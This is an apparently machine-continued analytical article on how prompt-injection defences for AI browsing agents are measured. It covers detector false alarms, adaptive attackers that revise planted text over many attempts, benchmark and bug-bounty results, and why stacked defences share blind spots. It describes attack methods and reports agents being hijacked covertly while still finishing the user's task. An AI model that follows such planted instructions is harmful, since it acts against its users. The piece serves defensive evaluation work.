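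The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on the task. Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, considers a browser AI low-risk if it can only summarise, because the impact of an attack grows with what the agent is allowed to do. A developer could therefore accept more false alarms while an agent is logged in to a mailbox than while it reads the news. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, and higher rates on job and shopping sites than on banking sites. The same detector score is thus weaker evidence of an attack when the page belongs to a bank than when it belongs to an obscure shop, though a missed attack on the bank's page could do far more harm.

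Developers can also reduce the harm each false alarm does. At BrowseSafe-Guard's false-alarm rate of 1.35% per page, about half of all 50-page tasks would include at least one false alarm, if errors on different pages are independent. If each alarm removes a page, the agent will do worse on many of those tasks. If each alarm pauses the agent to ask for approval, users may start approving by habit. Anthropic's method of leaving the page in place and adding a warning largely avoids both problems.

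Another response is to send flagged pages to a slower and more careful model. BrowseSafe-Guard can scan a million pages for about $180, and it flags about 13,600 of them. At the prices in *BrowseSafe++*, checking only those pages with a frontier model would add roughly $260 to $2,500, compared with $19,000 to $181,000 for checking all million.

If that second model were Claude Opus 5.5, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 540 false alarms and 78 correct ones would remain. Precision would rise from 0.7% to 13%, but the second model would miss a fifth of the attacks that BrowseSafe-Guard caught. The actual gain in precision would probably be smaller, since a harmless page that one detector wrongly flags is likely to be flagged by another.

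Willison doubts that filters deserve this much attention. He calls one that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" in security, because an attacker only has to find the few that still work. The calculations above assume that attackers don't adjust to the filter. This assumption fits the texts in the Common Crawl survey reasonably well, since 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions and about two-thirds of the archived pages had carried planted instructions for at least a year. A scanner with a high threshold can remove much of this repetitive material with few false alarms. If an attacker rewrites the text after each failure, lowering the threshold would interrupt every user more often and might still let some wording through.

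## Attackers who revise and retry

Most of the success rates so far come from fixed sets of attacks, which testers replay unchanged against each new model. These attacks were often written for a different model. An adaptive attacker instead sees how an attempt failed, revises the text and tries again, so an agent that passes a fixed test may still fail against someone targeting it specifically.

Fixed test sets also become less useful as developers train on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each retired a test on which their own models had scored close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 warns that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security".

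### How an adaptive test works

The *BrowseSafe++* researchers built an adaptive test called BrowseSafe-Adapt. In outline, it works like this:

1. The researchers set up a sandbox, a closed environment with the page, the user's task, tools and invented private data. They decide in advance what counts as success for the attacker.
2. The agent carries out the task on a page that contains the original planted text.
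3. A checking program compares the agent's answer, and any changes in the sandbox, with the attacker's goal.
4. If the attack failed, one model looks for the reason and another revises the planted text. Neither can change the user's task or the rest of the page.
5. The sandbox resets and the agent starts again. The test stops when the attack succeeds or the attempts run out.

Chen and colleagues ran this test on 1,024 tasks against each of seven agents, with up to 64 attempts per task. The attackers were general-purpose models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, not a specially trained attacker like OpenAI's. The table shows the share of tasks in which the attacker succeeded.

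| Agent | Original text | Within 64 attempts | Goals that only change the answer | Goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
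| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The fixed test understates how often attacks succeed and also gives a misleading ranking of the agents. Kimi K2 ties for second most resistant of the seven agents when attackers use the original texts, but it is the least resistant when they revise them. Claude Sonnet 5 moves from fourth to first.

All seven agents were worse at resisting attacks that only change their answer than attacks that change something else. The difference is small for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, against which each kind of attack succeeded on at least nine in ten tasks.

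Some tasks are also much easier to attack than others. The attacker worked on each agent separately, yet it succeeded against all seven on the same 284 tasks. It succeeded against Sonnet 5, the strongest agent, on 314 tasks, and on about 90% of those it also succeeded against the other six.

### Adding a scanner

Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, using their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, to check each page before the agent read it. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked and carried on with the task.

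| | No scanner | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded with the original text | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Within 64 attempts, goals that change something | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Average number of attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Legitimate tasks completed with no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

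The scanner slowed the attacker down but rarely stopped the attack permanently. Without it, the attacker succeeded on 79% of tasks within eight attempts. With it, the attacker had succeeded on only 70% after 16 attempts, but passed 79% before the 64th.

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with their original text, but the number of tasks in which those texts hijacked the agent fell by only about two-thirds, from 41 to 14. The few original texts that could hijack the agent were therefore probably harder to detect than the rest. Recall on a fixed set counts every text equally, so it can overstate how much harm a scanner prevents.

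Of the 862 attacks that eventually succeeded, 848 got past the detector. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker's goal was to disrupt the task and the block did that.

The scanner flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed fell by 6.6 percentage points. Nearly every false alarm seems to have made a task fail. Fewer tasks might have failed if the scanner had issued warnings instead of blocking pages.

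BrowseSafe-Guard received the pages as Markdown in this test. It performs noticeably better on HTML, so it might resist repeated attacks for longer if a developer gave it the HTML instead. How much longer is unclear, because its better HTML scores also come from a fixed test set.

Users would have had trouble noticing many of these attacks. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the agent also completed the user's task.

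### The Gray Swan benchmark

The most widely reported figures on repeated attempts come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company whose attacks OpenAI also used to test its models. Several AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped to build it. The benchmark uses attacks from public competitions such as the one Dziemian and colleagues describe. The organisers kept 1,130 of the competitors' attacks, each of which had worked against several models. The version in use in mid-2026 had 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen.

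Because the benchmark replays stored attacks, it measures what an attacker gains by trying again, not by revising. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports these chances of success:

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Anthropic's models ran without extra safeguards. The others ran in their publicly available form, possibly with safeguards, so the comparison may favour them in that respect.

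By September, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives Opus 5 a rate of 4.8% within 15 attempts on this version, more than double its earlier rate. The set-up had also changed, since safety classifiers now passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also rose, from 20.0% to the 27.0% that OpenAI reported on a Gray Swan set of almost the same size. The new attacks and scenarios therefore probably caused much of the rise.

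Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate on the enlarged benchmark, at 1.0% within 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. Browsing agents often work through the screen, so the 1.0% average probably understates the model's vulnerability when browsing.

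Anthropic also notes that models usually do worse on the benchmark if they were targets in the competitions, because the attacks fit them more closely, so it leaves those models out of its comparison. This is fair, but it means that every score comes from a model the competitors had not been attacking.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then:

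1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This is the same calculation that gave the chance of a needless pause in a long task. For Opus 5, p is 0.002, so the formula predicts 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, within 15 attempts. The published figure is 2.0%. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because even a one-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

Larger values of p produce larger gaps. VentureBeat reports results from a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through a graphical interface. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

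| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

For Opus 4.6, the formula gives an attack success rate of 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but the real attacker's rate was no higher than that after 200 attempts. With safeguards on, that 200-attempt rate was 57.1%.

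The formula gives the wrong result because it uses the same p for every scenario. If half of all attempts succeed in two of ten scenarios and none succeed in the other eight, the average p is 10%, and the formula predicts a 79% chance of success within 15 attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly break only the two weak scenarios, so the actual success rate is about 20%.

The correct calculation applies the formula to each scenario with that scenario's own p, then averages the results. This average is never higher than the result of putting the average p into the formula, and the two are equal only if all scenarios are equally hard. Attempts that resemble one another widen the gap, because a text that has just failed will probably fail again with small changes.

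Opus 5's results on a graphical interface show how strong this clustering can be. An automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of the successes were in one scenario, whereas the same number spread at random would have reached about nine.

The Opus 4.6 figures fit the same explanation. If that test also had 14 scenarios, the 78.6% without safeguards is 11 of them and the 57.1% with safeguards is 8. Three scenarios would then have withstood every attempt even without safeguards, and the safeguards would have protected three more.

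Revision has the opposite effect, because it raises p from one attempt to the next. In the BrowseSafe++ test, the original texts succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 4% of tasks. At that rate, the formula predicts 28% success within eight attempts, but the attacker reached 79%. For Kimi K2, the formula predicts about 31% within 64 attempts, and the attacker reached 95%.

Sonnet 5 is the exception. The formula predicts a 73% success rate against it, but the attacker managed only 31%, so revision did not make up for the many tasks on which Sonnet 5 resisted the attack. A one-attempt rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of a persistent attacker's success rate, which can be less than half the formula's prediction or three times as high.

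### Professional testers and live bounties

Anthropic also tests its models against attacks by professional red-teamers, who are hired to find weaknesses in a system so that they can be fixed. Its browser test has 129 environments that the models never see in training, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent is certain to see the attack, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded. The results below are for models using extended thinking and no other safeguards.

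| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 98 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |

Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the mid-2026 Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.6% within 15 attempts, compared with 5.9% for Sonnet 5, but it did far worse in the browser test. The Gray Swan benchmark has no separate browser category, so anyone choosing a model for a web-browsing agent should give more weight to the browser test. Anthropic does not say how much the red-teamers revised their attacks for each new model. If they mostly reused attacks, the low rates for the newest models partly reflect the age of those attacks.

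Gray Swan ran a week-long live bug bounty for Anthropic in which outside experts attacked current models for prize money. It covered 11 new scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. The organisers hid which model was which, and each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model.

Anthropic reports that 0.19% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, and the same share against Opus 4.8. The rate was 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the highest rate for any model in the contest was 14.29%. Anthropic's models again ran without the protections its products add.

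A rate of 0.19% is about one success in 530 attempts, but a determined attacker might need fewer. The total includes early drafts and entries by less skilled participants, and the limit of one success per scenario stopped anyone from reusing an attack that worked. Anthropic does not report how many of the 11 scenarios at least one participant broke, which would be more informative about persistent attackers.

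Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.19% of attempts in the bounty, 7.14% with the automated attacker on a graphical interface, and 31.5% in the browser test. The highest rate is more than 160 times the lowest because the attackers, scenarios and amount of preparation differed.

### Attackers outside the laboratory

Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker can practise on the exact test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the agent, and each further attempt raises the risk of detection. Developers can also update a detector quickly, as OpenAI did when it improved Operator's monitor in a day.

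Current attacks on the web fit this argument. The original texts in the BrowseSafe++ test, most of them from live websites, succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, which suggests that few of their writers had tuned them to a modern agent. New kinds of attack are appearing more slowly. Chen and colleagues counted 279 new combinations of attack type, placement and goal in the last quarter of 2025, but only 42, 72 and 19 in the first three quarters of 2026. A detector trained on the 2025 attacks would already have seen most of these combinations. However, their collection includes only pages that a classifier or a set of text patterns picked out, so it would miss attackers who have learned to avoid both.

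The claim that real attackers get little feedback is weaker. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial browsing agent and practise on it privately, so the victim's agent receives only the finished text. Practice on one model can also help against another. The Gray Swan attacks came from competitions against other models, but in a fifth of cases one of them got through to GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts. However, the attacker can't easily reproduce the victim's situation. BrowseSafe-Adapt had access to the user's exact task, whereas someone who plants a review on a shop's page has to guess what visiting agents will be doing there.

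Users may not be much safer when attackers have fewer tries. Eight attempts were enough to succeed against Flash-Lite on 79% of tasks without the scanner and 60% with it. A text that fails against one copy of an agent will probably fail against most of them, so emailing it to a thousand people does not give the attacker a thousand independent attempts. But the attacker needs only one success in private before sending a text out, and that text will probably work many times.

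Repeated attempts expose an attacker only if somebody detects them. A developer might notice a series of flagged pages with similar text and respond before an attack succeeds. BrowseSafe-Guard missed nearly all the texts that eventually worked. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the failed attempts it flagged, so their results do not show how much warning a developer would have had.

The effect of quick updates is the least tested part of the argument. The attacker learned from each of its 64 attempts against BrowseSafe-Guard, which stayed the same throughout. OpenAI's self-play, in which an attacker and its targets improved together, is closer to a real contest, but it trained the agents rather than a detector. A fairer test would retrain the detector on attacks it caught or users reported while the attacker kept revising, and count how many users the attacker reached before each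 update took effect.

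## What the layers stop when they work together

A deployed agent usually has several defences. Claude in Chrome combines a model trained to ignore planted instructions, probes that scan what the model reads, and a check on the agent's actions. An attack has to get past all three, so the combination should let through fewer attacks than any one layer alone. The reduction is smaller if the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

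### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose an attacker plants texts on 10,000 pages. On its own, a scanner would miss 10% of them, the model would follow 5%, and an action check would fail to stop 20%. If the layers fail independently, 1,000 texts get past the scanner, the model follows 50 of those, and the action check lets 10 through. The combined miss rate is the product of the three:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%

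Independence means that the texts one layer misses are no harder than average for the next. Without that assumption, the combined rate is:

P(S) × P(M | S) × P(C | S and M)

S, M and C stand for failures of the scanner, the model and the check, and the vertical bar means "given". P(M | S) is therefore the probability that the model follows a text the scanner has missed, and it can be far above 5%.

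Now suppose that 500 of the 10,000 texts are well disguised and the rest are blunt. Each layer has the same overall miss rate as before, but it misses disguised texts more often than blunt ones.

| | Blunt texts | Disguised texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Scanner alone misses | 600 | 400 | 1,000 (10%) |
| Model alone follows | 200 | 300 | 500 (5%) |
| Action check alone misses | 1,550 | 450 | 2,000 (20%) |
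| Get past all three | 2 | 216 | 218 (2.2%) |

The bottom row assumes that the layers fail independently within each kind of text. Even so, 2.2% of attacks succeed, about 22 times the simple product. The worst possible figure is 5%, the rate of the best single layer, which would occur if the other two layers missed every text that the model follows. If we know only each layer's miss rate, the combined rate could therefore be anywhere between zero and 5%.

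False alarms, by contrast, accumulate as layers are added. If three layers independently interrupt 2%, 1% and 3% of harmless tasks, together they interrupt 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 5.9%. Overlap lowers this total, because layers that flag the same harmless page interrupt the user only once.

### Evidence of shared blind spots

The BrowseSafe++ scanner test allows a rough check of the multiplication rule. The scanner blocked 94.5% of the attacked pages. If its misses were independent of which attacks hijacked the agent, about two of the original 41 hijackings would remain, but 14 remained.

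A larger test by Gray Swan supports the same conclusion, although it used coding agents rather than browsing agents. Anthropic reports the results in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, with and without Anthropic's probes. All the models in the table used extended thinking.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded without probes | With probes | Second rate as a share of the first |
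|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

If the probes and the model failed independently, the last column would be about the same for every model. Instead, the probes helped least with Sonnet 5, the hardest model to attack. The few attacks that could beat it were probably also the ones that the probes tended to miss. A probe only warns the model, so another possible explanation is that the warnings affect Sonnet 5 less.

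Anthropic says of its probes and action check that an attack "would have to defeat both independently". An attack does have to defeat both, but that doesn't make their failures statistically independent. Anthropic trains both its models and its safeguards on one growing library of successful attacks, so a kind of attack missing from the library may get past both. The action check should miss fewer of the same attacks as the other layers, since it examines what the agent is about to do rather than how the planted text is worded.

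### Claude's browser agent from 2025 to 2026

Claude's browser agent is the only product with published results over time, both with and without its safeguards. The tests changed, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

| Date and test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, launch of the pilot | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, adaptive attacker | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
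| May 2026, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| August 2026, harder attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (probes only) |
| August 2026, harder attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| August 2026, harder attacks | Claude Fable 5 | not given | 0.3% |
| September 2026, 110 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

In November 2025, improved safeguards seemed to reduce successful attacks more than a change of model did. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment and let it combine techniques already known to work. The safeguards from the pilot lowered the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards had a similar effect on three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate fell from 13.8% to 1.9%.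 Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 without any safeguards lowered the rate only from 13.8% to 8.0%.

In the August 2026 test, Anthropic replaced the older attacks with stronger ones from professional red-teamers and ran Opus 4.5 with its strongest safeguards from November 2025. The safeguards stopped about 5% of the attacks that succeeded without them, down from more than 80% in the earlier test. The probes had learned to recognise the attacks in use when they were trained, and a layer's miss rate on one set of attacks can be almost useless for predicting its miss rate on another.

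### Which layer deserves the credit

In the August test, most of the improvement came from the model. Without added safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.6% for Opus 4.5 and 3.8% for Opus 5, a drop of 13.8 percentage points. The probes and the action check then lowered the rate from 3.8% to zero.

The results of the 129-scenario test are harder to interpret. Adding safeguards to Opus 4.8 cut the hijacking rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, without safeguards, cut it from 31.5% to 3.7%. Either change alone was enough to prevent most of the hijackings, so the share credited to each depends on which is counted first.

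These figures also can't show whether the safeguards tend to miss the same attacks as the model. About 1.6% of the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8 alone also got past its safeguards. Roughly 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, so at the same rate, fewer than one would have succeeded with them. Seeing none is therefore what we would expect if the safeguards and the model failed independently. But even if the rate had been three times as high, there would still have been about a 10% chance of seeing none.

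The figures also don't separate the effect of the probes from that of the action check. For browsing, Anthropic reports results for the newer models with neither layer or with both. Its results with probes alone cover coding and computer use (operating a computer through its screen), and the computer-use results vary. With thinking switched off, the probes cut the attack success rate from 4.86% to 1.04% for Sonnet 5, but only from 3.57% to 3.29% for Opus 5. With thinking on, two of 2,800 attack attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded with probes, and the same number succeeded without them. The action check may therefore account for much of the protection in the browser, especially when the agent reads screenshots, but no published browser test shows how much.

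The configuration without safeguards is also artificial, because Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product in which the company ran its recent browser tests, always uses the probes. A user who turns off auto mode loses the action check but keeps the probes, and there is no recent browser figure for that combination.

### When one safeguard weakens another

The September 2026 results for Fable 5.1 show a different problem with stacked defences. Fable models have classifiers that screen for misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When one flags a request, an older and less capable model answers instead. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, which attackers hijacked in 31.5% of attempts in the May test.

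Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards against planted instructions, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. Splitting them by the model that was answering gives a very uneven result:

| Model answering | Approximate attempts | Successful attacks | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 itself | 924 | 8 | 0.9% |
| Opus 4.8, after a cybersecurity flag | 121 | 20 | 17% |
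| Opus 5, after a biology flag | 55 | 1 | 2% |

Opus 4.8 handled about a ninth of the attempts but accounted for more than two-thirds of the hijackings. A classifier meant to stop misuse by users had switched some of the most dangerous pages to this weaker model. The model's weakness may not explain the whole gap, because planted text that looks like a cyberattack is more likely to trigger the switch and may also be unusually effective against any model.

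The coding tests had the same pattern. In the 200-attempt test above, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 happened when Opus 4.8 answered in its place, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. On Gray Swan's benchmark of stored attacks, however, the switch to Opus 4.8 made no noticeable difference: attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs with Opus 4.8 answering and four of 5,471 with Fable 5.1.

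With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 browser attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and none succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. One attack succeeded against Fable 5, after a switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them occurred in scenarios where little harm was possible. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still relies on older models for some requests. In most Claude applications, it sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Other recent models are themselves at least about as resistant to prompt injection as their predecessors. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its September system card. Pogorelec (2026) describes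 a similar improvement in Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

### Why one model has several success rates

Opus 5 alone has four different results from Anthropic's browser tests without probes or an action check:

| Test | Share of attempts | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Original test from the pilot, now retired | 0% | 0% |
| 129 scenarios, July 2026 | 3.7% | 8.5% |
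| Harder attacks, August 2026 | 3.8% of attacks that reached the model | not given |
| 110 scenarios, September 2026 | 2.09% | 6.4% |

The columns differ because they use different units. In the September test, attackers succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios but in only about 23 of 1,100 attempts, because even in the scenarios they eventually broke, most attempts failed. The success rate also depends on the number of tries allowed, and the rate for 100 attempts can be many times the rate for one.

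Some planted texts never reach the model, perhaps because the agent takes a different route through a site. If an agent reads half the planted texts and follows a fifth of those it reads, the success rate is 20% of the attacks encountered but 10% of the attacks planted. Anthropic used the stricter measure in November 2025 and August 2026, counting only attacks the model encountered. In the August test, Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks than the newer models, so counting all planted attacks would have made it look safer than it was. For the September test, Anthropic removed this difference by choosing scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack.

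No attack from the original pilot test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even with probes and action checks switched off, so Anthropic moved to stronger attacks. These raised the success rate from zero to 3.8% against Opus 5 and from 8.0% to 17.6% against Opus 4.5, although neither model had become more vulnerable.

Anthropic also changed how it judges success. The model that graded attacks in November 2025 is no longer available. Its replacement is more capable, and people now review the attacks it counts as successful, so fewer failed attacks are counted as successes. The later tests also used extended thinking, which the November tests did not.

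Whether thinking is on can matter more than the choice of model. In the computer-use test, 0.18% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking and 3.57% without, a twentyfold difference. Earlier system cards didn't show this difference because Gray Swan had accidentally left thinking on in the Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking". The card for Fable 5.1 uses the correct settings.

### What zero successes can prove

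In the July result for Opus 5, no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This held only with auto mode on, and a sample of 129 does not rule out a fair number of failures. The Decoder's headline still suggested that the model may have solved browser-based prompt injection.

If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with zero successes is the one that makes this chance 5%:

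(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 129 scenarios, the upper limit is 3/129, or 2.3%, so an attacker might be able to break up to about one scenario in 43. For the 110 scenarios in the September test, the limit is 2.7%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a successful attack.

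The scenario limit is safer for judging whether an attacker can find any way in. Counting all 1,290 attempts (ten at each of 129 scenarios) makes the result look much stronger, with a limit of 0.23%, but the rule assumes that trials are independent, and attempts at the same scenario are not. The 48 or so successes against the unprotected Opus 5 all fell in 11 scenarios.

Fable 5 failed in one of the 110 scenarios with auto mode on. By the same reasoning, its true failure rate could be as high as about 4%, while the rate for the models that never failed in the test could be as high as 2.7%. These results alone give little reason to prefer one of those models over Fable 5.

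Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. For the September scenarios, red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed those attacks against newer models with auto mode. Nobody revised the texts to get past the probes or the action check, so the zero result applies only to attackers who had not practised on the full system.

A tailored attack can succeed far more often than earlier tests suggest. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside test of auto mode in Claude Code in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be up to 4.2%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack that worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries. The 4.2% limit held only for attacks resembling the 72 scenarios,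 and Rehberger's was of a different kind.

### What the companies disclose

VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about planted instructions by mid-2026. Anthropic reported tests in four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and the browser) and, for three of its tests, showed how the attacks' success rate grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta had published results on AgentDojo.

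OpenAI has since published much more about its models, including how often they withstand its automated attacker and what happens after 15 attempts. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that one of the company's cheaper models resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. These model scores don't measure how often a browsing agent fails with its monitors and confirmations switched on.

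The table adds Perplexity and compares results for whole systems.

| Company | Attack success with the defences combined | Layers measured separately | Legitimate tasks completed with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for its browser agent | Model in the browser; probes and action check in other settings | Not beside the browser results |
| OpenAI | No figure for its browser agents | Model, Operator's monitor, confirmations | Not beside the attack results |
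| Google | No figure for Chrome's agent | No figures for its classifier or critic | No figure |
| Perplexity | No figure for its Comet browser | Its BrowseSafe detectors | Yes, for a test agent with one scanner |
| Meta | Yes, for LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo | Action check | Yes, on AgentDojo |

OpenAI came closest to measuring the layers together in January 2025, when none of 77 injection attempts against Operator got past both the monitor and the model. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still have been as high as 3.9%, even for similar attacks.

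In the table, only Perplexity's researchers and Meta report results for both attacks and legitimate tasks. Both found that the defences made agents fail some legitimate tasks, but neither group tested a commercial browsing agent.

Even a perfect security score is hard to interpret without knowing how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes. In the WebTrap file-system test, filters stopped every attack, but the agent also failed every task its users had set. Claude's browser agent surely does far better, since the coding version of its action check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of actions. But if the browser version had the same error rate and its errors were independent, about 18% of tasks with 50 checked actions would be wrongly blocked at least once. Claude can often finish another way after a block, but Anthropic has not reported how often it does so in the browser.
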